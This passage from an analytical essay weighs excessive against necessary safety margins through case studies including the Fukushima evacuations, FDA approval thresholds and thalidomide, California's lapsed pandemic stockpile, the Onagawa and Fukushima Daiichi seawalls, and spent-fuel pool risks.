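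All of these deaths come from burning coal in place of nuclear power. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the closure of all nuclear plants in the United States. If coal, gas and oil filled the gap, air pollution would cause an extra 5,200 deaths in a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. If renewables filled most of it, air pollution would cause 260, according to Power Technology's *Research suggests replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels could increase air pollution*. *S* in the formula therefore varies twentyfold with the choice of replacement, and a government that wants to close its reactors can reduce the harm by closing its coal plants first.

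### Leaving Fukushima in a hurry

On 12 March 2011 the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 km of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. People between 20 and 30 km away were to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. The nursing homes in Minamisoma lay outside the compulsory zone, but they moved all their residents within about two weeks because of fear of radiation and shortages of food, petrol and medicine.

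*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 715 people who had lived in five evacuated nursing homes, including 328 who were there on the day of the earthquake. After the evacuation, the death rate rose from 15 to 40 per 100 person-years, 2.68 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). Seventy-five of the 328 had died by the end of the study, compared with about 28 expected at the earlier rate.

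The results varied widely between homes. At one, the death rate didn't rise. It had its own medical staff, suitable vehicles and government help, and it moved its residents only once. Three others left on 19 March without government help and travelled about 300 km to places that were not ready for them. Residents slept on thin floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Good planning probably saves lives, but a fifth home also had government help and good vehicles, and its death rate nearly quadrupled. Its residents needed more intensive care to begin with.

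This study couldn't separate the effects of the evacuation from those of the earthquake, because every home had experienced both. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, therefore compared three of the homes with two in the nearby city of Soma that had not evacuated. In the 90 days after the earthquake, the death rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level in the Soma homes and about eight times in the evacuated homes. Some residents would evidently have died even without an evacuation, but the evacuation killed many more.

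Murakami and colleagues then estimated how much life expectancy the evacuation had cost, and how much radiation would have cost if people had stayed.

| Scenario | Life expectancy lost (person-days) |
|---|---|
| Leave within two weeks, as happened | 11,000 |
| Leave after 90 days, once hospitals were ready | 27 |
| Stay, and receive 2 rem in the first year | 1,100 |
| Stay, and receive 10 rem in the first year | 5,800 |

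*The first row counts the 191 residents' losses from the evacuation. The others count losses from radiation among the residents and 184 staff. Source: Murakami and colleagues.*

The 11,000 person-days lost amount to about 58 days for each resident. Even a dose of 10 rem, twice the annual limit for American radiation workers, would have caused residents and staff together to lose only about half as many person-days. Cancer from radiation usually takes years to appear, so it does little to shorten the lives of people in their eighties.

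The figure of 27 days for a delayed departure is too optimistic. It includes only harm from radiation, and leaves out any deaths from an orderly evacuation and any harm if the homes had run short of food, medicine or staff during three months in a half-deserted city. The comparison also depends on knowing how much radiation escaped, and in the first days nobody knew whether the reactors would release far more. A manager who feared that might reasonably have wanted to leave, though perhaps only after finding a place with beds for the residents.

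Hospital patients fared even worse. More than 50 died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. They had not received excessive radiation. Evacuation can be dangerous in other disasters too. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* cites a study of long-stay residents in four American hurricanes, in which evacuation raised the chance of dying within 90 days from 2.7% to 5.3%.

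### Staying away for years

*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) covers only long-term or permanent moves, which are a different precaution from leaving for a few weeks. The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that would be worth paying for the life expectancy it adds, so a measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much. This is another version of the test for an excessive margin, using months of life instead of deaths.

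By the J-value test, none of the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima was justified. After Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people, and another 220,000 from 1990. The test supports moving between 26% and 62% of the first group and none of the second. The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* says relocation after Chernobyl was worth its cost for people who would otherwise have lost about nine months of life or more. In the second group, even the 900 people at most risk would have lost only three months by staying. In an article for PolicyBristol, one of the researchers put the average gain from the Fukushima evacuation at less than three months.

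For comparison, they note that air pollution shortens the average Londoner's life by four and a half months. Like the comparison with natural radiation, this shows how small the risk is, but not whether it is worth removing.

The team's leader, Philip Thomas, criticised only moves lasting a year or more. The Japan Times' *Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money, study says* (2016) reported that he thought a temporary evacuation could be sensible. In a related review, Ashley and colleagues describe the alternative for Chernobyl as a short evacuation, a vigorous clean-up and a later return.

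This part of the criticism seems stronger than the part about the first two weeks. A government has to guess in the first days how bad an accident will get, but it has time to measure the fallout street by street before deciding whether people should stay away for years. The economist Oka studied food limits, decontamination and relocation after Fukushima and found that most measures cost more than 100 million yen (roughly $1 million at the time) per year of life saved, and some cost a billion yen.

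The J-value leaves out some considerations. A parent may not want to raise a child on contaminated soil, however small the average risk, and Heinzerling and Ackerman's objection about consent applies to people who never chose to live with fallout. But forcing people to move also overrides their consent. A government could instead tell people how much life expectancy they would lose by living there, pay for the clean-up, and compensate both those who return and those who don't.

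In their study of electricity prices, Neidell and colleagues counted the evacuation deaths as harm from the accident, but Nomura and Murakami's results suggest that many of them were harm from a precaution. If a better evacuation would have prevented most of these deaths, the next accident could be much less deadly than Fukushima, which weakens the case for keeping the reactors off.

### Two ways to get a drug wrong

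A drug regulator can withhold a benefit without pushing anyone towards a new danger. In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful, which statisticians call a Type I error, or by rejecting or delaying one that works, which they call a Type II error. AI companies can make similar errors when they filter requests to their systems.

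When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified. Prescriptions show which of the patients who became ill had taken the drug, and when. Newspapers can print their photographs, and Congress can ask the official who signed the approval to explain it.

If the FDA delays a good drug, people die of the disease it would have treated, and their death certificates list only the disease. Suppose the disease kills 10,000 patients a year and the drug would have saved a fifth of them. Once the drug is on sale, a statistician can calculate that a year's delay led to 2,000 deaths. But nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved, and their families have no reason to connect the deaths to the FDA. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore prefer to delay, for much the same reason that officials leave old nuclear rules alone.

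The public can notice patients harmed by slow drug approval, but usually only when those patients can identify themselves before they die. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they had the disease, they knew which drugs were in trials, and they were organised. The FDA went on to create quicker routes to approval for serious illnesses.

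### A different threshold for each disease

When a company tests a drug, some patients will do better by luck. The FDA conventionally accepts a trial as evidence that a drug works only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well. Lowering this threshold would let fewer useless drugs pass, but trials would also be more likely to miss drugs that work unless companies made them larger, which takes longer and costs more.

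The usual threshold is the same for a rash as for a fatal cancer. In their 2019 paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients. Their result depends on how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial, how many people have the disease, how much harm the side effects of a useless drug would do to each patient, and how much harm the disease does to a patient who goes without a working drug. They took the last from American data on death and disability. They also counted harm to people in the trial, some of whom receive a useless drug or miss out on a good one.

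A simplified version, which leaves out the harm during the trial, is

expected harm = (1 − *q*) × *α* × *H*₁ + *q* × *β* × *H*₂

where *q* is the chance that the drug works, *α* the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* the chance that a good one fails. *H*₁ is the total harm from approving a useless drug, and *H*₂ the total harm from rejecting a good one. For a trial of fixed size, choosing *α* also fixes *β*, so we can look for the *α* that makes the sum smallest.

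The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, half of the drugs tested work, and approving one that doesn't causes 1,000 units of harm. The trial is just large enough to detect a working drug 80% of the time at the usual 2.5% significance threshold.

| Harm from rejecting a good drug | Best threshold (*α*) | Chance of missing a good drug (*β*) | Expected harm at 2.5% | Expected harm at the best threshold |
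|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (mild disease) | 2.4% | 20% | 33 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 113 | 81 |
| 5,000 (deadly disease) | 20% | 2.4% | 514 | 163 |

The usual 2.5% threshold is almost exactly right for the mild disease, but for the deadly one it causes three times as much expected harm as necessary, nearly all of it to patients who never get a drug that works. In this example, a regulator who uses 2.5% for every disease is treating wrongly approving a drug as about five times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, whether or not anyone has made that judgment.

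Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found the same pattern. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of patients, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By their reckoning, the FDA is far too strict about some diseases and slightly too lax about others.

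With a threshold of 25%, about 17% of the drugs approved for the deadly disease in the table would be useless, not 25%. Under the usual threshold, the share would be 3%. A patient with a few months to live might well accept the higher risk.

The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, which is stricter than a single test at 2.5%. A useless drug would pass two separate tests at that level only about once in 1,600 attempts. But the FDA often accepts less evidence for cancers and rare diseases, so it already adjusts for severity to some extent. Under the model, it would do so openly, with a number that outsiders could check.

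### How easier approval changes the drugs and the evidence

The model's least reliable input is the chance that a drug works, which Isakov and colleagues set at one half. That may be reasonable for drugs that now reach the last stage of testing, because companies know the test is hard and drop their weaker candidates before paying for it. If the test were easier, companies would have reason to submit more of those weaker candidates.

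Suppose only one in ten of the drugs for the deadly disease worked. The best threshold would fall from 20% to about 5%. If the regulator kept it at 20%, about two thirds of the drugs it approved would be useless, and patients and doctors would have no simple way to tell which third worked. Updating the share of working drugs in the model would correct the threshold, but a regulator might not notice that the share had changed until it had approved many useless drugs.

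Easy approval also makes it harder to find out later whether a drug works. Once patients can buy the drug, few will join a trial that gives them an even chance of getting a placebo, and a company with a profitable product has little reason to test it again. The regulator can require a further trial as a condition of approval, but it must then be willing to withdraw the drug from people who believe in it.

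One example is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in June 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain. None of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the trials showed it helped patients, and three of them resigned in protest. Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and the manufacturer dropped both the drug and its confirmatory trial in 2024. The approval gave patients very little access, and nobody found out whether the drug worked. Alzheimer's is a terrible disease with few treatments, so the model would imply a loose threshold. The looser decision failed here partly because doctors and insurers didn't trust it.

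This is one case, and the quicker approval routes have also brought good cancer and HIV drugs to patients years earlier. But it suggests that *H*₁ should include more than side effects, because a bad approval also reduces some of the trust that later approvals depend on.

### Thalidomide

The best-known argument for caution, the case of thalidomide, predates the modern rules. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. The company complained repeatedly about the delay. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a report that the drug could damage nerves in the hands and feet, and asked whether it might also harm an unborn child.

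In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in West Germany. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. The United States had only a small number of cases, most of them caused by samples that the company seeking to sell the drug there had already given to doctors.

Kelsey was right, and an official who had approved the drug on time would have done enormous harm. Isakov and colleagues' reasoning also supports her decision, because a regulator should be strictest when delay would do little harm (*H*₂) and approval might do a great deal (*H*₁). Sleeplessness and morning sickness rarely kill anyone, and other sedatives were available, so a year's delay did patients very little harm. The possible harm from approval was large and poorly understood.

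A stricter statistical threshold would not have helped. Thalidomide did make people sleep, so it could have passed an efficacy trial at any threshold. American children were protected because Kelsey, the reviewer, asked about a harm that nobody had tested for, and because the delay was long enough for the answer to arrive from Europe. Her case shows the risk of relying on the model's assumption that the regulator already knows roughly how bad the side effects could be.

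Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had since fallen by more than half, with no clear improvement in their quality. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. Still, thalidomide would have failed on safety under the old law, so the case for Kelsey's caution doesn't automatically justify every requirement that followed.

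The FDA eventually approved the drug, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It still causes the same birth defects, so doctors prescribe it under strict controls to prevent pregnancy. The patients who now take it have much more to lose by going without it.

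## Why a reserve that is never used may still be necessary

Frances Kelsey learned within about a year that she had been right to doubt thalidomide, because patients in other countries were already taking it. Few precautions get such a clear test. If a depot keeps three metres of its tank empty for 30 years and nothing overflows, that record is little help in deciding whether the space was wasted or prevented an overflow, especially when such accidents are rare.

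### What 30 quiet years can show

Suppose an accident has the same chance *p* every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that still fits the record reasonably well, we set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If it were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of an accident by now. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons for values of *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular disaster can rule out only rates above about 3%.

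The depot's 30 quiet years rule out only overflow rates above about 10% a year. In the fuel tank example, a tank with no margin overflows in 8% of years, so about one such tank in twelve would also go 30 years without an overflow. The depot would need 30,000 quiet years to show from its record alone that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year. An industry could collect that many years sooner by pooling the records of 1,000 depots, but only if the depots were alike. And because the tank always had three metres of margin, we can't tell from its record what would have happened with two.

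The 10% is an upper limit, though, and using it as an estimate would be a mistake. If the manager entered it in the model as the chance of an overflow with three metres of margin, the best margin would come out at seven metres. If the true chance is 1%, the best margin is still three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds can backfire in this way when people use them to make decisions, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For the depot, that means using both the record and everything the engineers know about how often gauges stick and valves close late.

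### A loss that ordinary years don't reveal

Now add to the model a tail risk, a rare outcome so harmful that it can dominate the expected loss. Suppose a small share *f* of overflows catch fire and destroy a nearby town, killing about a thousand people. At $14.2 million per death, and with something added for the buildings, the fire costs $15 billion. The expected loss per overflow is then

*L* = $10 million + *f* × $15 billion

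Each metre of margin still costs $60,000 a year and halves the chance of an overflow.

| Share of overflows that destroy the town | Expected loss per overflow | Best margin | Chance of 50 years without a town fire, with 3 metres of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $11.5 million | 3 metres | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 million | 5 metres | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 | $160 million | 7 metres | 99.5% |

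A seven-metre margin would leave the depot's ten-metre tank 70% empty. The extra four metres cost $240,000 a year and prevent about $1.5 million of expected loss a year when losses to the town are included. They look wasteful to anyone who judges by ordinary years, because they prevent only about $94,000 of ordinary damage.

The last column is a problem for both sides. Depots in all three rows would almost certainly go 50 years without a town fire, so nobody could tell from the record which row their depot was in. They would have to work it out from how fuel vapour spreads and how close the houses are. Someone who wants a wider margin could also assert a larger *f*, and nobody could use the record to disprove it.

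### Weitzman, Nordhaus and unlimited losses

The expected loss can even become infinite if the tail is "fat" enough, meaning that the chances of larger losses fall slowly enough. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is 1 in 100, the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times rarer. Each size of disaster then adds $10 million a year to the expected loss, so the total has no limit if there is no largest disaster. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times rarer instead, the total would be only about $11 million a year.

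In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we don't understand a system well. Scientists have to estimate both how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and how wrong they might be. That second uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a single best model would imply, and more data doesn't fully remove it. Weitzman also assumed that a dollar matters more to people the less they have left, so losing nearly everything is far worse than the dollar value of the loss suggests. Under these assumptions, there is no limit to what society should give up to avoid a catastrophe, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

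The Yale economist William Nordhaus (not the Nordhaus who wrote about reactor costs) objected that the theorem, taken literally, would justify unlimited spending on every imaginable disaster, from asteroids to climate change, when no society can spend without limit on even one. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, he agreed that Weitzman had made an important point but held that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. The tail has to be fat and, as he explained in a later paper, the possible loss has to be unlimited.

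Capping the loss gives a more manageable answer. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, a summary of the dispute, puts the yearly chance of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and says the US government was spending $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. If the asteroid killed all 8.2 billion people alive, and we valued each life at $14.2 million, the expected loss would be about $1.2 billion a year. That could justify spending much more than $4 million, but not an unlimited amount, and tracking is worth only as much as the expected loss it prevents.

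Nordhaus also thought that people would learn about the climate in time to change course. People can reasonably hope to do that when a danger develops over decades, but not when it arrives within an hour.

Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss can't guide spending. Every policy, however cautious, has some tiny chance of ending in catastrophe, so every policy's expected loss would be infinite and nobody could rank them. Arguments about human extinction from AI face the same difficulty. But Weitzman's practical point still holds when the expected loss is finite. In the depot's worst case, the rare fire accounts for $150 million of the $160 million expected loss. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

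### California's pandemic reserve

In 2006, when health officials feared that a strain of bird flu would begin to spread between people, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed spending $400 million to prepare California for a pandemic and other disasters. The California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006) said that nobody could predict whether this strain would cause a pandemic, but argued that supplies bought for one would also be useful in other emergencies. The legislature's analyst wanted to cut the package by a third, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal* (2006).

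The state eventually spent more than $200 million. It bought 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds, according to CalMatters, a Californian news site. It also bought three mobile hospitals for $18 million.

By 2011 the expected pandemic had not come, as the 2009 swine flu was much milder than officials had feared, and the new governor, Jerry Brown, faced a deficit of about $26 billion. The State of California's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011) budget cut the $1.7 million a year for storing and maintaining the mobile hospitals. Lance Williams, one of the reporters who later investigated the cuts, told the Center for Public Integrity that the cuts saved about $5.8 million a year in all. *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), a Los Angeles Times article by the legislator Bonnie Lowenthal, warned that without maintenance the hospitals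 would be "as good as useless" in a disaster, because testing the equipment and updating the medicines would take too long.

The saving was only about one part in 4,500 of the deficit, so the cut looks foolish in isolation, but hundreds of small programmes could have been defended on the same grounds. The legislature was also taking $2 billion from Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for the poor, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. The title of Fox and Hounds Daily's *Brown’s Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later* seems about right. In 2013 the administration still had no plan to maintain the hospitals, the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) reported. A bill to spend $2 million on them passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, as one of its authors recalled in CalMatters (2020).

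California had given away its stockpiled ventilators by the time covid arrived in 2020. It released 21 million masks, some past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*. Hospitals rationed masks, and some nurses worked in makeshift ones.

California might not have needed everything it had lost, and the masks were probably the most serious loss. In April 2020 the state lent 500 ventilators to other states through the national stockpile, though Good Morning America (2020) reported that California had just refused Riverside County's request for the same number. The state also has five mobile hospitals from the federal government, and they got little use during the pandemic.

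Keeping the masks looks worthwhile even given only what people knew in 2011, before covid. The $5.8 million figure is probably too low, because masks expire. At roughly $1 each and a shelf life of about five years, replacing 50 million of them would cost another $10 million a year, for a total of about $16 million. If a severe pandemic comes once in 50 years, which is a guess, the state would spend about $790 million per pandemic. At the $9.1 million that the US Department of Transportation used for a death in 2012, the reserve would have to prevent 87 deaths each time to justify that spending. A flu as deadly as that of 1918 would kill more than 200,000 people in a state of 37 million.

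Keeping the reserve in hospitals could also be cheaper. A 2020 law requires California's hospitals to keep a three-month supply of protective equipment. Hospitals use masks every day, so they can use the oldest boxes first and throw few away. By late 2024 the state was cutting its own stockpile budget again, by nearly $40 million over four years. It held 101 million masks, 26 million more than its guideline recommended, so this wasn't obviously a repeat of the earlier mistake.

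### Putting spare capacity to use

Spare staff and money, unlike masks stored in a warehouse, can do other work until an emergency, which might make a reserve easier to defend. In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), the management researchers Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how much their output would suffer if staff had to spend 10% of their time on unrelated work, or if the budget fell by 10%. Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Nohria and Gulati's explanation was that people with no slack lack the time or money to try anything uncertain, while people with a great deal of it stop dropping weak projects.

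The study measured innovation, not accidents, so it doesn't show that a middling safety reserve is best. In a pandemic, a hospital with a middling reserve of ventilators may still have only half the number it needs. The "middle" was also relative to the departments in the survey, so it can't be used to work out how many spare controllers an air traffic centre should have.

The study suggests that idle capacity has some value in quiet years, and that too much of it can make people careless about how they use it. Using a reserve for innovation also creates a conflict, because an engineer running an experiment can respond to an emergency only if the experiment can wait. A company that wants spare people for both purposes should probably decide in advance who has to drop which work in an emergency.

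### Two nuclear plants and the same tsunami

On 11 March 2011, waves about 13 metres high struck two Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa. Ryu and Meshkati (2014) point out that the plants had similar reactors and the same regulator. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but all three of its reactors shut down safely, while three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down.

Two accounts explain how the plants came to be so different. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) is by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (2012), by Sasagawa and Hirata, gives the view of Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric, where they worked.

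| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Highest wave expected at first | 3.1 m | about 3 m |
| Main site | 10 m (units 1–4) | 14.8 m |
| Seawall | 4 m (breakwater 5.5 m) | 14 m |
| Emergency generators | 2 m (units 1–5) | 14.8 m |
| Highest wave expected in 2002 | 5.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Wave in 2011 | about 13 m | about 13 m |

*Heights are above a local reference level close to sea level. Sources: National Research Council; Sasagawa and Hirata.*

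Both companies first expected a wave of about 3 metres. Tohoku Electric then consulted a committee of nine experts, who noted that earthquakes farther south, like those of 869 and 1611, might produce higher waves. They advised that a site at around 15 metres would be high enough. TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had a natural bluff about 30 metres high and cut it down to 10 metres. According to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015), the lower site made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater, and put the reactors closer to bedrock.

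In 1970 a critic could have called Onagawa's margin excessive, since the site was almost five times as high as the expected wave. In 2011 the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the tsunami. Luck played a part in the outcome. Tohoku Electric had already compared possible site levels and found around 15 metres the most suitable, so the experts may only have confirmed its choice. One of the plant's five outside power lines also happened to survive.

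TEPCO's original choice is easier to excuse than its later ones. In the 1960s geologists were only beginning to accept plate tectonics, and engineers commonly relied on records of past waves. But by 2001 researchers had evidence that very large tsunamis might strike this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2002 a government body concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the fault offshore. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that the water from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, close to the height of about 15.5 metres that it reached in 2011.

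TEPCO did not build new defences in response. Its staff later said that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, that government agencies did not expect one there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. The company asked Japan's civil engineering society for a review, which would take about three years. The National Research Council found this lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO had acted on other new information about earthquakes and waves.

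Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who study tsunamis, think that following international practice would have prevented the Fukushima accident, but Japanese courts have been more forgiving. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives of the plant's operator, holding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size from a 2002 assessment (Newsday, 2025). In June the Tokyo High Court also found the tsunami "not foreseeable" in a separate case about the managers' liability, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

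The courts had to decide whether to hold people legally responsible. Whether a precaution was worth buying is a different matter, and a precaution can be worth buying against a danger that probably isn't real. Suppose TEPCO's managers had given the 2008 calculation only a 10% chance of being right. If it was right, a huge wave would come about once in 1,000 years and cause an accident costing $200 billion. Measures with an even chance of preventing the accident would then be worth

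$200 billion × 1/1,000 × 10% × 50% = $10 million a year

The National Research Council lists several relatively modest options, such as sealing building entrances, raising the batteries and switchgear, and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It cautions that these might not have been enough, but might have limited the damage and given the operators more time. A new harbour wall would have cost much more, and on these numbers TEPCO could reasonably have waited for the review before building one.

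TEPCO could not have settled the matter from its industry's record. Japan's reactors had run for a combined 1,500 years or so without a severe accident, but by the rule above, that was consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 500 per reactor per year. The record also pooled Onagawa with Fukushima Daiichi, so it could not show whether their risks differed.

Japan spent heavily on tsunami protection in some places. After a tsunami in 1993, it spent over $600 million, or about $130,000 per resident, on protecting and rebuilding the island of Okushiri, and the population still fell by a third. A breakwater at Kamaishi cost nearly $1.5 billion and largely collapsed in 2011. Japan could have spent too much on some stretches of coast and far too little on others.

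### Hindsight in both directions

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged before any flood said it should. Among those who learned that a flood had followed, more than half said the city should have paid for the precaution.

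The TEPCO example needs care because the 2008 calculation is famous for having come true, and few people remember the alarming calculations that didn't. It should be compared with everything else the managers had to consider in 2008, so the sum above uses only a 10% chance that the warning was right.

The same error also makes reserves look wasteful when no disaster comes, and it gets less attention then because nobody holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong. Between 2006 and 2011, Californians learned very little about the chance of a pandemic, but their state's budget changed. The budget was a legitimate reason to reconsider spending on the unused mobile hospitals, but the five years without a severe pandemic were not.

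In 2020 California set up eight temporary care sites to prepare for a surge of covid patients. The sites cost $187 million to equip, staff and run, according to figures in KQED's *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals*, and the state needed far fewer beds than it had planned for. Janet Coffman, a health policy professor, told KQED that although the winter was bad, "it could have been even worse". To judge the sites fairly, we would have to know how likely a worse winter looked that spring, and whether the state could have prepared for it more cheaply.

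The Onagawa nuclear plant now has a seawall that rises 29 metres above sea level, and engineers there plan for a wave of 23.1 metres. The wall may be too high, since people who have just lived through a disaster can overestimate the next one. But 50 years without a wave reaching it would be almost no evidence that the wall is too high.

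## Tests for telling an excessive margin from a necessary one

When a quiet record can't settle whether a margin is too wide, six other questions can help:

1. What does the last unit of protection buy?
2. Which failure does it stop, and does another safeguard already stop that failure?
3. Do people draw on it under stress?
4. If they gave it up, could they rebuild it in time?
5. What happens when they withdraw it in a limited trial?
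6. Who decides, and who suffers if the decision is wrong?

Any of them can mislead, in ways that are fairly easy to predict.

### What the last unit buys

At the fuel depot, the managers compared the cost of each metre with the fall in expected loss. Governments often look at the cost per year of life saved instead. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compiles published estimates for 587 American measures, the list that Heinzerling and Ackerman later reprinted in part. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The money spent to save one year of life through the median toxin control would save about 147 through the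 median medical measure.

The follow-up study behind the figure of 60,000 lives covered 185 measures, according to Priorities in Health's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, a total that Tengs and Graham thought the same money could double. But the data included 79 toxin controls that had never taken effect, and Heinzerling suspected that the study had counted their costs as money available for other programmes, even though nobody was spending it. Heinzerling could not settle the point at the time, because Tengs and Graham declined to answer questions about it.

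Lists like this also give the cost of a whole measure, which can hide an excessive last step. The depot's five metres together cost 39 cents per dollar of loss prevented, but the fifth metre alone costs $2.40 per dollar of loss prevented.

### Which failure it stops

Nuclear plants keep used fuel in deep pools of water because it stays hot for years after it leaves the reactor. American operators expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing, but that never happened on a large scale, so they fitted tighter racks. Many pools now hold about four times as much fuel as their designers planned, according to *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*. If a crowded pool lost its water, the metal tubes around the fuel could catch fire and release caesium-137, the main contaminant that forced people off the land around Chernobyl and Fukushima. After about five years of cooling, operators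 can move fuel into dry casks, which need only air to cool them.

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC considered making operators move all spent fuel older than five years from pools to dry casks, to limit the damage from a fire in a drained pool. But since the terrorist attacks of September 2001, plants have had to keep portable pumps, hoses and spray nozzles for topping up a leaking pool. The National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016) gives the NRC staff's results for a pool in Pennsylvania after a very large earthquake.

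| | Chance that the earthquake causes a release | People displaced by a release, crowded pool | People displaced by a release, thinned pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoses work | 0.036% | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Hoses fail | 0.69% | 4.1 million | 81,000 |

*Adding water can make the rare remaining releases slightly larger. Source: National Academies.*

Moving the old fuel into casks keeps about four million people in their homes if the operators can't get the hoses working, but gains almost nothing if they can. The casks are therefore worth buying only as insurance against the failure of another safeguard.

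This test can mislead because safeguards that look independent on paper can fail together, as the cables at Browns Ferry did. When the NRC's staff estimated how often operators would succeed with the hoses, they assumed that enough people would be available and that no damaged reactor would block the way to the pool. An accident like Fukushima, where three reactors melted down on the same site, could make both assumptions false.

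### Whether people draw on it under stress

The spent fuel pool at Fukushima's unit 4 held an entire reactor core that workers had recently unloaded for maintenance. When the cooling stopped, the pool's water began to evaporate. *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* (2016), by the Princeton researchers von Hippel and Schoeppner, reconstructs what happened next. TEPCO pumped in about 1,000 tons of water from 22 March, but thought the pool was full when some of the water was running straight into an overflow tank. With that water alone, the top half of the fuel would have been exposed by about 8 April, and a fire would have followed.

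On 8 April, 2.5 metres of water still covered the fuel. About 600 tons of water had leaked into the pool past a gate from the flooded space above the reactor next to it. Workers had filled that space to shield themselves from radiation during the maintenance. Nobody had planned to use it to protect the pool, so an engineer listing the defences against a pool fire would have left it out. It's therefore worth checking past emergencies for unplanned protections as well as planned ones.

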